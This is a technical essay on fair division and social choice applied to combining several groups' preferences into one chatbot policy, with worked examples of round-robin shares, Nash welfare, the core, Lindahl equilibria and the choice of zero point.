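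The round-robin and pessimistic shares can both be very low, however. In one of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, two people face eight issues, and one cares equally about all eight while the other cares equally about only four. The second person's pessimistic share is zero, because the four issues they would get to decide could be the four they don't care about. The guarantee therefore allows all eight issues to go the first person's way. The round-robin share entitles the second person to two of the issues they care about. But it falls far below the proportional share when one issue matters far more than the rest. If group 3 valued request 1 at 100 and the others at 1 each, its proportional share would be 35 and its round-robin share 2.

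### Turn-taking can waste value

Turn-taking meets both shares by construction, and Conitzer and colleagues prove that it is also proportional up to one issue. The group's highest value, v(1), is at least 1/n of the total value of the first block of n issues, v(n) is at least 1/n of the second block, and so on, so v(1) plus the round-robin share is at least the proportional share. A group that has not won its most valuable issue would therefore reach its proportional share by winning it. If it has already won that issue, a slightly longer argument shows the same for the most valuable issue it lacks.

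But turn-taking can leave people worse off than necessary. In the six-request example, the unlucky sequence led to replying Y to requests 3 and 6, with returns of 4, 4 and 5. Replying Y only to request 1 gives each group 5, which is better for groups 1 and 2 and no worse for group 3.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate a second kind of waste with two people and two issues. Each issue has an extreme alternative, worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, and a compromise worth 2/3 to both. When they take turns, each person chooses the extreme alternative that favours them and gets a total of 1. Choosing the compromise on both issues would give each of them 4/3, but turn-taking never selects it because it is nobody's favourite.

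A better order of turns does not always help. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) describes two people who rank eight private goods identically. With alternating picks, each can get at best the first, third, fifth and seventh goods, worth 19 to the first person and 25 to the second. If the first person takes the two best and two worst goods and the second takes the middle four, they get 20 and 26. Both prefer this split to any outcome of taking turns, but alternating picks cannot give one person the top two goods and the other the middle four.

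### Adding Pareto optimality

One way to remove the waste is to start from the turn-taking outcome and keep making changes that help someone and hurt nobody. No group's return ever falls, so every group keeps its round-robin share. A more direct route is leximin, the egalitarian rule that puts the worst-off group first. Conitzer and colleagues first scale each group's returns so that its round-robin share is 1. (Groups whose share is zero need a small extension of the argument.) Turn-taking then gives every group at least 1, so the leximin outcome, which has the highest minimum, does too. It is also Pareto optimal, because any outcome that helped someone and hurt nobody would rank higher under leximin.

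The choice of units can determine whether groups get their round-robin share. In the six-request example, the rescaled rule replies Y to two of group 3's top three requests, which gives groups 1, 2 and 3 returns of 4, 4 and 9. If group 3 had reported its values divided by 20 and nobody had rescaled them, leximin would reply Y to five of the six requests. Groups 1 and 2 would then get 1 each, half their round-robin share.

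Maximum Nash welfare does well on proportionality up to one issue, but it guarantees only 1/n of the round-robin share. The proof resembles the earlier one. Choose units in which every group gets 1 from the outcome with the largest product, and suppose that group i's round-robin share is more than n. Cut i's sorted list into p blocks of n issues, find the issue in each block from which the other groups get the least combined, and let i decide all p of these issues. Group i now gets more than n. In each block the others lose at most 1/n of what they got from it, so their total loss is at most (n−1)/n and the product of their returns is at least 1/n. The new product is more than n · 1/n = 1, which contradicts the choice of outcome.

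This bound is close to the best possible. Conitzer and colleagues construct a case with n groups and n issues in which group 1 gets a value of 1 from each issue decided its way, so its share is 1. Every other group cares about one issue of its own and also gets a small bonus if issue 1 goes against group 1. If group 1 won issue 1, each of the others would lose only this bonus, but the product multiplies all n−1 losses, and their combined effect outweighs group 1's gain. With their choice of bonus, group 1 can end up with about 40% of its share when there are ten groups and about 5% when there are a hundred. The guaranteed minimums are 10% and 1%, and in general no proof could raise the guarantee by more than a factor of order log n. The same rule guarantees much more for private goods, where it meets the pessimistic share in full and always gives more than half of the round-robin share.

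Leximin guarantees the round-robin share and Nash welfare guarantees proportionality up to one issue, each with Pareto optimality. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether one outcome can always have all three properties. A Pareto optimal outcome can give every group its round-robin share and still fail proportionality up to one issue. Suppose two groups disagree on seven issues. Group A values the first at 3 and the other six at 1 each, and group B values all seven at 1. If A wins the first issue and B wins the rest, both get at least their round-robin share of 3, and neither can gain without hurting the other. But A's proportional share is 4.5, and winning one more issue would bring it only to 4. Leximin would produce a more even split here that has all three properties, so the example doesn't settle the question.

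No later paper seems to have answered this question for public decisions. The nearest result is in *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar, 2021), which studies how to choose k items for common use, such as books for a library, and proves that leximin has all three properties in that setting. The round-robin share there is larger relative to what a group could get, because no group can block a book. A group that picks last still gets its favourites, so its share is the value of its k/n best books (rounded down), and any selection that meets this share is proportional up to one good. In a public decision, another group can settle an issue against a group, so meeting the round-robin share no longer guarantees proportionality up to one good, as groups A and B show.

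### The cost of computing a good outcome

Taking turns requires almost no computation, but adding Pareto optimality makes the problem NP-hard, even for the pessimistic share. A suitable outcome always exists, but it is hard to find. Conitzer and colleagues' proof uses a case with as many issues as groups. On every issue, each group has an alternative worth slightly less than 1 to it and nothing to anyone else. Other alternatives are worth 1/3 to each member of some trio of groups. Everyone's pessimistic share is then slightly less than 1. If some choice of trios includes every group exactly three times, then every Pareto optimal outcome that meets everyone's share gives each group exactly 1. An algorithm that found such outcomes quickly could therefore also determine whether such a choice of trios exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Any outcome that meets the round-robin share also meets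 the pessimistic share, so the round-robin share is at least as hard to combine with Pareto optimality.

Garg and colleagues add that leximin is also NP-hard to compute for public decisions, and that maximum Nash welfare is NP-hard even when every value is 0 or 1. This hardness matters less if there are few groups. For public goods, they give algorithms that are practical when the population has only a few distinct types and the values are small whole numbers.

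Conitzer and colleagues also left open how hard it is to compute an outcome that is both Pareto optimal and proportional up to one issue. According to the survey *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023), Barman and Krishnamurthy found a fast algorithm for private goods. *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation* (2019) also covers items that some people dislike. Its method first divides the items into fractions so that everyone has a full proportional share, then makes the division Pareto optimal, and then rounds to whole items. Improving a whole-item division directly is risky, because a change that hurts nobody can still destroy proportionality up to one item.

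### Later versions of turn-taking

In their paper on externalities, where people also gain or lose from what others receive, Aziz and colleagues change how a group picks its issue. Suppose a group's options are worth 11 and 10 on one issue, and 5 and 0 on another. Under the original procedure, the group picks the first issue because 11 is the highest value available, although it gains only 1. Under their Max-Min Round Robin, it picks the issue with the largest gap between its best and worst alternatives, which here is the second. Each group is then guaranteed at least the total of its worst alternatives plus every n-th entry in its sorted list of gaps. Changing one decision would bring it at least one n-th of the way from its worst possible total to its best. The procedure also works with negative values.

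*Temporal Elections* (2024) reaches the same share by studying repeated votes. Voters approve or disapprove of options in each round, and a voter who could be satisfied in μ rounds must be satisfied in at least μ/n of them, rounded down. With yes-or-no preferences, the sorted list is μ ones followed by zeros, so this minimum equals the round-robin share. A simple greedy algorithm achieves it.

Turn-taking requires the groups to see all the issues in advance, but a chatbot receives requests one at a time. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) summarises work by Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Dominik Peters on votes that arrive in sequence. They prove that a rule named after the mathematician Phragmén, which doesn't use information about future votes, satisfies a condition called Strong PJR. For a single voter, this condition reduces to the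 guarantee in *Temporal Elections*, so with yes-or-no preferences everyone can have the round-robin share without knowing the later issues in advance.

The same researchers tested several proportional rules on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They treated each country as one voter and learned its preferences from about 200 comparisons. A single model trained on the pooled answers behaved much like majority rule. Training a separate model for each country and combining the models' votes proportionally made satisfaction more equal but slightly lowered its average. The result is encouraging for proportional methods in general, but the experiment did not test turn-taking, and no decision affected which dilemma came next.

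### Taking turns over the states of a policy

When replies don't affect which requests arrive, each state is an issue weighted by its frequency, so the round-robin share applies directly to policies. Unequal frequencies weaken the guarantee. If one type of request makes up half of the traffic and five others make up a tenth each, a group that values every request equally can count on only 20% of its maximum when it picks last among three groups.

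The share also depends on how finely the developer sorts requests into types. Suppose the developer splits a type into equally frequent subtypes that every group values alike. Group 3's preferences are the same in every row:

| Types of request | Round-robin share | Pessimistic share |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | 5 | 3 |
| Type 1 split in two | 4.5 | 3 |
| Every type split in two | 5.5 | 3 |
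| Every type split in three | 6 | 3 |

As the subtypes become finer, the round-robin share approaches the proportional share. The pessimistic share stays at 3, which is how much group 3 values the third of all traffic it cares about least.

Turn-taking has a more serious problem when replies affect what comes next. Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example, whose first reply either closes the conversation or invites a follow-up, closes in style X and invites in style Y. The second reply can use either style. Group 1 gets 1 for each reply in style X, and group 2 gets 1 for each reply in style Y. Either group could get a return of 1 if it alone chose the policy, so each has a proportional share of 1/2.

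There are two states, so each group gets one turn. If group 2 goes first, it chooses Y for the first reply, group 1 chooses X for the second, and both get 1/2. If group 1 goes first, it closes every conversation after the first reply. Group 2 then controls a state that no user reaches, and gets nothing. The formula would have guaranteed it 1/2 if both messages always arrived.

The round-robin share seems to have no established definition for a Markov decision process. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies proportionality when constraints link the issues, but a constraint only rules out certain combinations of decisions and doesn't change how often an issue comes up. One could define the share as the return that the last group can guarantee when groups take turns, each fixing the action in one state per turn. In the chatbot example, this would give group 2 a share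 of zero, even though a deterministic policy gives both groups 1/2.

A more promising idea is for groups to take turns over time instead of over states, with each group controlling whole conversations. Because group 2's conversations are twice as long, each group gets half of all replies if group 1 controls two conversations for every one that group 2 controls. Equal numbers of conversations would unfairly give group 2 two thirds of the replies. This is the averaging construction for the proportional share, with a timetable instead of the lottery. The system has to keep count of conversations, and the method works only if one conversation doesn't affect the next.

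### When the smaller shares matter

The round-robin and pessimistic shares matter little when a policy may randomise, because it can always meet the proportional share and therefore both of these smaller shares. Maximising Nash welfare over randomised policies gives every group its proportional share and is also Pareto optimal, so the question that Conitzer and colleagues left open no longer arises. In their example with many groups, group 1 would get its full share instead of a small fraction of it. Randomising also makes leximin easier to compute. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) shows that finding the leximin lottery is no harder than maximising total utility, which for an MDP is an ordinary planning problem.

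Even for deterministic policies, the round-robin share falls short of the proportional share by at most v(1), the value of a group's most important issue. For a chatbot that distinguishes thousands of types of request, none of which dominates, the two shares are practically equal. The difference is large only when a few important decisions must be the same for everyone, such as a short list of rules about what a chatbot may discuss. If there are fewer rules than groups, some groups get no turn, and the round-robin and pessimistic shares are both zero.

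## The core: what a coalition is owed in proportion to its size

All the shares so far protect one group at a time. That is why all of them allow the policy with returns of 2, 2 and 15, under which two thirds of the population get a third of what they want. Conitzer and colleagues asked whether public decisions permit a stronger notion of fairness than proportionality. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* answers with the core, a concept from cooperative game theory that protects every coalition, meaning any set of groups that could make a common demand. A coalition S blocks a policy π if some other policy π′ satisfies

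(|S|/n) · Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every group i in S,

with strict inequality for at least one of them. The core consists of the policies that no coalition blocks.

Without the factor |S|/n, a single group could block every policy except its own favourites. The factor scales a coalition's claim by its share of the population. Groups 1 and 2 can propose always replying X, which is worth 6 to each, but as two of the three groups they can count only two thirds of that, or 4. This is still more than the 2 each gets from the policy they object to, so they block it.

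A coalition of one blocks a policy exactly when its return is below its proportional share. The coalition of everybody has a factor of 1, so it blocks exactly when the policy is not Pareto optimal. Every policy in the core is therefore proportional and Pareto optimal, and with only two groups the core requires nothing more. With three or more, the core also requires that no coalition of intermediate size blocks the policy. For example, if half the population has identical preferences, it gets at least half of its maximum return.

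The members of a coalition don't have to agree on every request. Suppose group 2 comes to prefer Y on request 6, so it no longer forms a single bloc with group 1. The two groups can still propose X on the first five requests and a coin toss on the sixth, which is worth 5.5 to each. They block any policy that gives both of them less than two thirds of 5.5, or about 3.67, whereas each group's individual proportional share is only 2.

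The core guarantee makes the list of groups much less important. If every person counts as a separate group, each person's proportional share shrinks to almost nothing, but people who want similar things can still combine their claims. With population weights, a coalition's total weight replaces |S|/n, and splitting a group into identical parts changes nothing as long as the parts share its weight.

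### From personal taxes to a share of the policy

The idea comes from public finance. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described a way to fund a public good by charging each person a different price, set so that everyone wants the same amount of it. Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that this outcome, called a Lindahl equilibrium, exists under fairly general conditions and lies in the core, but his proof gave no practical way to find it.

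*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) applies this to cities that let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. A coalition with a fraction |S|/n of the residents gets that fraction of the money, and it blocks an allocation if it could spend its share in a way every member strictly prefers. The prices are hypothetical. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for a broad class of utilities and tests a related heuristic on real votes from a Stanford budgeting platform. On those votes, the heuristic found core outcomes that also maximised total utility.

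A policy has no budget to divide, so the 2018 definition scales returns instead. For randomised policies with linear returns, scaling the budget and scaling returns are nearly the same, since two thirds of the budget corresponds to choosing the policy two thirds of the time and getting nothing the rest of the time. The two versions differ when the policy is not allowed to randomise.

### Why the largest product lies in the core

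Maximising Nash welfare over randomised policies already secures every proportional share. The same argument, taken slightly further, shows that the result lies in the core. Let d* be the occupancy measure with the largest product of returns. The earlier proof looked at small steps from d* towards each group's favourite. But no small step towards any point d of the polytope can raise the logarithm of the product, so

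J₁(d)/J₁(d*) + … + Jₙ(d)/Jₙ(d*) ≤ n for every d.

Policies with this property are called proportionally fair, a term from Frank Kelly's 1997 work on sharing network capacity. Proportional fairness means that if we switch to any other policy, the average percentage change in the groups' returns is never positive.

Now suppose a coalition S blocks d* with some d. Then Jᵢ(d)/Jᵢ(d*) is at least n/|S| for every member and larger for one of them, so the terms for the |S| members add up to more than n. The remaining terms are not negative, so the full sum also exceeds n, which contradicts the inequality.

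Lindahl's prices lead to the same policies. Treat each deterministic policy a as an item for sale, and give every group an imaginary budget of 1/n and its own price pᵢ(a) for each item. A lottery x over these policies, with probabilities x(a), is a Lindahl equilibrium if

- no group spends more than its budget on x, so Σ pᵢ(a)·x(a) ≤ 1/n, summed over all a;
- no group could buy a higher return with that budget, even if it were free to buy any quantity of any policy;
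- the groups' prices for each policy add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 for the policies that x uses.

*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof of a result that specialists had long known. For lotteries with linear utilities, maximum Nash welfare, proportional fairness and Lindahl equilibrium select the same lotteries, and a group's utility is the same in all of them. The prices pᵢ(a) = Jᵢ(a)/(n·Jᵢ(x)) connect the three concepts. At these prices, a group gets the same utility per unit of money from every policy it values, so it has no reason to buy anything other than x. The limit on each policy's total price across groups is the proportional fairness inequality divided by n.

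Linear returns are sufficient for a non-empty core but not necessary. In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) study organisations that train one shared model without pooling their raw data. They prove that the core is never empty if each organisation's utility is continuous in the model's parameters and, for every positive weighting of the utilities, the models that maximise the weighted sum form a convex set. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so for them they guarantee only an approximate core within a neighbourhood of the trained model.

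### The convex program

For a policy in an MDP, the whole computation fits in one program:

maximise Σᵢ log( Σ d(s,a) · Rᵢ(s,a) ), with the inner sum over all pairs (s,a),

subject to the linear conditions that define the occupancy polytope, including the flow condition that balances the time spent in each state against the flow into it.

Each return is linear in d and the logarithm is concave, so this is a convex program that standard solvers can handle. The returns must be nonnegative, and every group needs at least one policy that gives it a positive return. Normalizing the solution d within each state gives the policy, though this step needs care when returns are long-run averages and the system can get stuck. With population weights, each logarithm is multiplied by αᵢ.

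The program needs one variable per state-action pair. A lottery over deterministic policies would need one per policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially. For example, six requests with two possible replies each give 12 state-action pairs but 64 deterministic policies. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use the lottery form for a text generator. They maximise Nash welfare over lotteries on complete statements, then derive the probability of each next token.

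The program does not require the issues to be independent. In the chatbot example, the first reply either closes the conversation in style X or invites a follow-up in style Y. Suppose groups 1 and 2 want replies in X and group 3 wants replies in Y. If a fraction x of all replies are in X, the returns are x, x and 1−x, and their product is largest at x = 2/3. One solution has an occupancy of 1/3 for a first reply in X, 1/3 for a first reply in Y and 1/3 for a follow-up in X. The policy therefore invites a follow-up half the time and answers every follow-up in X. Groups 1 and 2 each get 2/3 and group 3 gets 1/3, which is exactly what each side can claim. Turn-taking over states failed in this chatbot because one group could stop the other's state from ever arising, but the program avoids this problem because its flow condition accounts for how often each state arises.

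### The core in the example of six requests

An efficient policy replies Y to request 1 first, then to requests 2 and 3, which group 3 values equally. If it replies Y t times per round on average, with t between 1 and 3, the groups' returns are 6−t, 6−t and 4t+1. The product (6−t)²(4t+1) is largest at t = 11/6. The policy that maximizes the product therefore always replies Y to request 1, replies Y to request 2 five times in six, and replies X otherwise. The returns are 25/6, 25/6 and 25/3, or about 4.17, 4.17 and 8.33. Their product is about 144.7, slightly above the 144 of the best deterministic policy.

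To check that this policy is proportionally fair, let another policy give groups 1 and 2 a return of x′ each and group 3 a return of y′. The inequality is

2x′/(25/6) + y′/(25/3) ≤ 3, which simplifies to 4x′ + y′ ≤ 25.

Every X adds 4 to the left side, and every Y adds group 3's value for that request. The most any policy can reach is 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 25, so the policy passes.

The Lindahl prices lead to the same result. Replying Y to requests 1 and 2 costs 0.32 each for groups 1 and 2, and 0.36 for group 3. Replying Y to request 1 alone costs 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 for groups 1, 2 and 3. Each set of prices adds up to 1. The Nash policy is a lottery that replies Y to both requests five times in six and to request 1 alone otherwise. Always replying X costs 0.48 for group 1, so if it spent its third on that policy instead, it would get only 69% of it, which again gives it 25/6.

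| Policy | Returns | A coalition that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 6, 6, 0 | group 3 |
| Y on request 1 only | 5, 5, 5 | group 3 |
| Average of the three favourites | 4, 4, 6 | all three |
| Fair coin on every request | 3, 3, 9 | groups 1 and 2 |
| X on requests 5 and 6 only | 2, 2, 15 | groups 1 and 2 |
| Y on requests 1 and 2 | 4, 4, 9 | none |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 4.17, 4.17, 8.33 | none |

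The core usually contains more than the Nash policy. Here it contains every Pareto optimal policy that gives groups 1 and 2 between 4 and 4.75 each, with group 3's return falling from 9 to 6 as theirs rise. The best deterministic policy is at the end of this range where group 3 gets 9. It is not proportionally fair, because replying Y to request 1 alone would raise the returns of groups 1 and 2 by 25% each and lower group 3's by 44%, an average gain of about 2%. Someone who accepts the core but sees no special reason to maximize the product of returns could defend any policy in the range.

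### When the policy may not randomise

Three groups of equal size share a chatbot that receives a single request. Each group has its own favourite reply, worth 1 to that group and 0 to the others. If the policy always gives the same reply, two groups get 0. Either of those groups can claim 1/3 on its own, so either can block the policy. If only such policies are allowed, the core is empty. A policy that gives each reply a third of the time would satisfy every group's claim.

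*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* therefore gives the existing outcome an allowance. Choose units in which each person's most valuable alternative on any issue is worth 1. A coalition now blocks an outcome c only if it has a proposal c′ with

(|S|/n) · uᵢ(c′) ≥ uᵢ(c) + α for every member i,

again with one strict inequality. The paper proves that for independent issues an outcome that survives with α = 2 always exists, and that local search finds one with α barely above 2 in polynomial time.

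Maximum Nash welfare does not achieve this without randomisation. The paper's counterexample has ten issues and twenty people. Ten of them each care about a different issue and get a utility of 1 if it goes their way. The other ten want the opposite on every issue, and get 1 for each issue they win and 0.1 for each they lose. Any issue that goes to the second ten leaves one of the first ten with zero, so the rule gives all ten issues to the first ten. Everyone then has a utility of 1, which is above everyone's proportional share. But the second ten would get 10 each if they won every issue, and as half of the population they can claim 5 each.

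The remedy is to add 1 to each person's utility before taking logarithms, and so maximise Σ log(1 + uᵢ(c)), which stays finite when someone's utility is zero. When the chosen alternatives are removed one at a time, the losses on this scale add up to at most 1 per person, and so at most n for everyone together. The gains from putting in the alternatives from a coalition's proposal c′ add up to at least the sum of uᵢ(c′)/(uᵢ(c) + 2) over its members. If the coalition could block despite the allowance, this sum would exceed n, so at least one swap would increase the total being maximised. One unit of the allowance comes from the added 1, and the other from the alternative that each swap brings in.

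In the case of the twenty people, though, the new rule goes to the other extreme, giving all ten issues to the second ten and nothing to the first ten. The paper considers this arguably fairer because the first ten cannot agree on what they want. That seems wrong, since their wishes concern different issues and are fully compatible. As half of the population, they could together claim 0.5 each, but the allowance cancels this claim because none of them cares about more than one issue. Randomised Nash welfare does much better here, giving each of the second ten 5 and each of the first ten 5/9.

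The allowance is also too generous for small problems. In the example of six requests, it even permits the policy with returns of 2, 2 and 15, because groups 1 and 2 fall short of their claim by exactly 2. When there are thousands of types of request, a shortfall of two hardly matters to a group that cares about many.

Any allowance below 1 is too small in some cases. Suppose ten people face thirteen issues. Eight can each give a benefit of 1 to any one person, and five can each give 1 to any two people. The total benefit is 18, so either at least two people get at most 1 each, or nine people get 2 and the tenth gets nothing. In the first case, those two people could together win all five shared issues and split the other eight, for 9 each. As a fifth of the group, they can claim a fifth of that, or 1.8 each. In the second case, the tenth person could win all thirteen issues alone and claim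 a tenth of that benefit, or 1.3. With more people and issues of the same kind, the smallest sufficient allowance approaches 1. The paper proves that an allowance of 1 is enough for private goods but leaves open whether it is enough for public decisions.

When constraints link the issues, the known guarantees are weaker. If the chosen items must form a matching (pairs with no member in common), the paper's guarantee requires an allowance of at least 14 and a small multiplicative concession. For general budget constraints, the allowance can grow with the size of the problem, but only logarithmically. None of these results covers deterministic policies in an MDP where replies affect what comes next.

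### Committees always have a core

*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) answers the oldest open question about deterministic cores. In these elections, each of n voters approves some candidates, and k candidates win seats. A coalition S claims seats instead of scaled utilities, so it may propose up to k·|S|/n candidates. It blocks the chosen committee if every member approves of more candidates in the proposal than in the committee. The paper proves that there is always a committee that no coalition blocks, and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the authors, and the proof checker Lean has verified the existence theorem.

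Becker, Greger and Peters had already proved, in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), that the core is never empty in elections with at most seven distinct ballots. Other earlier work had proved existence for a weaker version of the core, in which a coalition can object only if it is larger than its fair size by some factor. That factor fell from 16 in 2020 to about 3.65 in 2025 and 2 in 2026.

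The new proof uses payments that resemble Lindahl's prices. Each voter has a budget of 1, spends part of it on committee members they approve and keeps the rest in reserve. The reserve must be at least as large as any single payment the voter makes. No committee member may receive more than n/k, and the supporters of any losing candidate must have less than n/k in reserve combined. Now suppose a coalition S proposes a set T. Let each member of S keep paying for the committee members who stay, and pay their whole reserve to every newcomer they approve. Each member gains more approved candidates than they lose, and their reserve is at least as large as any payment they drop, so they now pay at least 1 in total. The candidates in T therefore receive at least |S| altogether. But each receives at most n/k, and newcomers receive less, so |S| is smaller than |T|·n/k and the coalition is too small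 to propose T. The rule searches for the committee and payments with the most even spending, by a new measure of evenness. Becker and colleagues show that if the supporters of a losing candidate had n/k or more in reserve, swapping one candidate would make the spending more even.

This does not contradict the empty core for three groups and one request. With three voters, three candidates and one seat, a lone voter is entitled to a third of a seat, which is too little to elect anyone, so every candidate is in the core. The theorem also does not cover strength of preference. It would suit a developer who asks people to approve principles from a long list and then adopts ten of them, but it does not help with choosing a reply to each request, where every request has its own list of alternatives and some requests matter more than others.

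### A coalition that cannot leave

Groups 1 and 2 cannot leave with two thirds of a shared chatbot, although the word "blocking" suggests that a dissatisfied coalition could walk out. With private goods it could, by taking its share and dividing it among its members.

Even where leaving is possible, the core does not describe what a coalition would get by leaving. The organisations studied by Ray Chaudhury and colleagues could, in principle, form smaller alliances and train their own models. Each alliance would then get the full benefit of its model, not a benefit scaled down by |S|/n. Likewise, groups 1 and 2 would get 6 each from a chatbot of their own, and group 3 would get 18 from its own. No shared policy could match that, so a policy's being in the core does not give any group a reason to stay.

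A more plausible reading is that a coalition with two thirds of the population controls the policy two thirds of the time. It chooses π′ during that time and can't count on getting anything from the remaining third. The core then guarantees that no coalition could do better by relying only on its own share of control. A developer could at least carry out this arrangement. Cookson and colleagues use a version of it for harmful decisions, in which the coalition assumes that everyone else will use the remaining probability in the way that is worst for it. For goods, the worst outcome is assumed to be worth zero, so a coalition's claims depend on which outcome each group values at zero.

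It is harder to explain why a coalition should have control in proportion to its numbers. In participatory budgeting, the money is public and residents arguably own equal parts of it, but nobody owns a share of a chatbot's policy in that sense. The thought experiment shows what equal influence for each person would imply for coalitions, but not why each person should have equal influence. Someone who thinks a small group with far more at stake deserves extra weight can add that weight to the definition and get a different core that is just as stable.

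A group can lack a valid complaint against a policy without having agreed to it, so Blair and Larson overstate the case when they suggest that all parties have implicitly agreed to an outcome in the core. Group 3 gets less than half of its maximum from the Nash policy and would prefer many others, but it has no complaint that meets the core's standard. That standard requires an alternative that improves the return of every member of the complaining coalition S by a factor of at least n/|S|. This is sensible because it makes a coalition name a specific policy and sets a higher bar for smaller coalitions.

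Proportional fairness can be justified without coalitions, because switching from a proportionally fair policy to any other would not bring an average percentage gain. This is probably the better argument for a developer choosing a single policy, though it assumes that a 10% gain for one group should offset a 10% loss for another of equal size.

Both arguments assume that the groups report their values honestly, and Fain and colleagues point out that core outcomes are easy to manipulate. Suppose group 1 values reply A at 1/3 and reply B at 2/3, while groups 2 and 3 value only A, at 1. If every group reports honestly, the Nash policy always gives reply A, and group 1 gets 1/3. If group 1 claims to value only B, the policy gives B a third of the time and A otherwise, which is worth 4/9 to group 1 by its true values. Group 1 gains by hiding that it also values A, because the policy still gives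 A often to satisfy the other groups.

In this case the gain shrinks as more groups join those that want A, but not if the others are indifferent. When only two groups have a preference, and they lean in opposite directions with values of 1/3 and 2/3, one can raise its return from 1/2 to 2/3 by exaggerating, no matter how many indifferent groups there are. A group can be sure of such gains only if it knows the others' preferences quite precisely. If it knows only the distribution they come from, its expected advantage disappears as the number of groups grows.

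## Costs, harms and the choice of the zero point

Like the proportional share, the core does not depend on the unit in which a group measures its rewards, but it does depend on where the group's scale starts. Add a constant k to group i's reward for every reply. The condition for group i to join a blocking coalition S then becomes, after rearranging,

(|S|/n) · Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) + (1 − |S|/n) · k.

A positive k makes it harder for the group to complain, especially in a small coalition.

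Three equal groups share a policy that answers one request with either X or Y. Groups 1 and 2 get 1 from X and 0 from Y, and group 3 gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. If the policy replies X with probability p, the returns are p, p and 1−p, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that can invite follow-ups, so Nash welfare is again largest at p = 2/3. It is also the only policy in the core, because groups 1 and 2 together can claim 2/3 each and group 3 can claim 1/3.

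Adding 1 to group 3's reward for both replies leaves its ranking of all policies, and of all gambles between them, unchanged. However, its return is now 2−p, which is never below 1, while its claim is only a third of 2. It can no longer block anything, and the core becomes every p from 2/3 to 1. The product p²(2−p) keeps rising up to p = 1, so the policy that maximizes Nash welfare always replies X. Adding only 1/2 would give the same result.

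Adding the same constant k to all three groups' rewards doesn't solve the problem. The Nash policy then has p = (2+k)/3, which again reaches 1 at k = 1, and the core widens in both directions until it contains every policy at k = 2. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls the missing property zero independence. Total utility satisfies it, but Nash welfare and the egalitarian rule do not.

Comparisons between replies cannot determine what constant to add to a group's rewards, because the constant cancels out. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a separate reward function for each group from such comparisons and then maximise Nash welfare. They add a fixed constant k to keep every return positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. When k is large, log(k + J), where J is a group's return, is roughly log k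 + J/k, so maximising the product becomes nearly the same as maximising the sum. A developer who picks a large constant just to keep the logarithms well behaved therefore moves towards maximising the sum, the rule that Nash welfare was supposed to replace.

### Choosing a benchmark

Bargaining theory removes the constant by measuring each group's gain over its disagreement point, which is what the group gets if cooperation fails. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a designer has to specify this fallback for each agent but usually leaves it implicit.

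In the example, suppose the benchmark is worth r to each of groups 1 and 2 and s to group 3, on the original scale from 0 to 1. Maximising (p−r)²(1−p−s) over policies that leave nobody below the benchmark gives

p = (2(1−s) + r)/3, as long as r + s is at most 1.

| Benchmark | Worth to groups 1 and 2 (r) | Worth to group 3 (s) | Chosen p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst policy | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
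| A reply picked at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Status quo: always X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Status quo: always Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal, which group 3 likes almost as much as Y | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Refusal, which groups 1 and 2 like almost as much as X | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A separate chatbot for each group | 1 | 1 | none qualifies |

Work on policy aggregation usually sets the zero point at each group's worst policy. Alamdari and colleagues, for example, rescale every group's returns so that its worst policy is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. This doesn't affect their own methods, which use only each group's ranking of policies. The choice does matter for the core and Nash welfare, because it lets replies that nobody wants affect the outcome.

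Suppose the model could also give a reply Z, an insult aimed at group 3, worth 0 to groups 1 and 2 and −1 to group 3. Group 3's worst policy is now to always reply Z, and setting the value of that policy to zero adds 1 to all of group 3's rewards. The Nash policy moves from p = 2/3 to p = 1, although it never uses Z. In effect, group 3 loses its entire say over X and Y because the model could have insulted it. This is a serious defect for a language model, which can produce many kinds of abuse.

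A status quo benchmark gives every group a veto over changes that would hurt it. In the example, any change hurts someone, so the policy stays as it is. If most current models give secular replies, as Zhang and colleagues found, this benchmark protects those replies from any change that secular users would dislike. A random benchmark treats the two replies alike, but in the example it gives two groups no more influence than one. It also depends on how the developer lists the replies. If the list has two variants of X and one of Y, a random choice gives X two thirds of the time.

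Refusal is a more plausible disagreement point because a developer can have the chatbot decline when people cannot agree on an answer. But it favours groups that don't mind refusals over groups that need an answer. It also gives groups a reason to exaggerate how content they would be with a refusal. If the groups like refusal enough that r + s exceeds 1, no mixture of X and Y is at least as good as refusal for every group, and the chatbot always refuses.

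The last row resembles the benchmark in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), which is the best a group could do if groups shared no information. That benchmark works when groups face a common learning problem and can all gain from one another's data. Here the groups disagree about what the chatbot should do, so no shared policy gives every group at least its benchmark.

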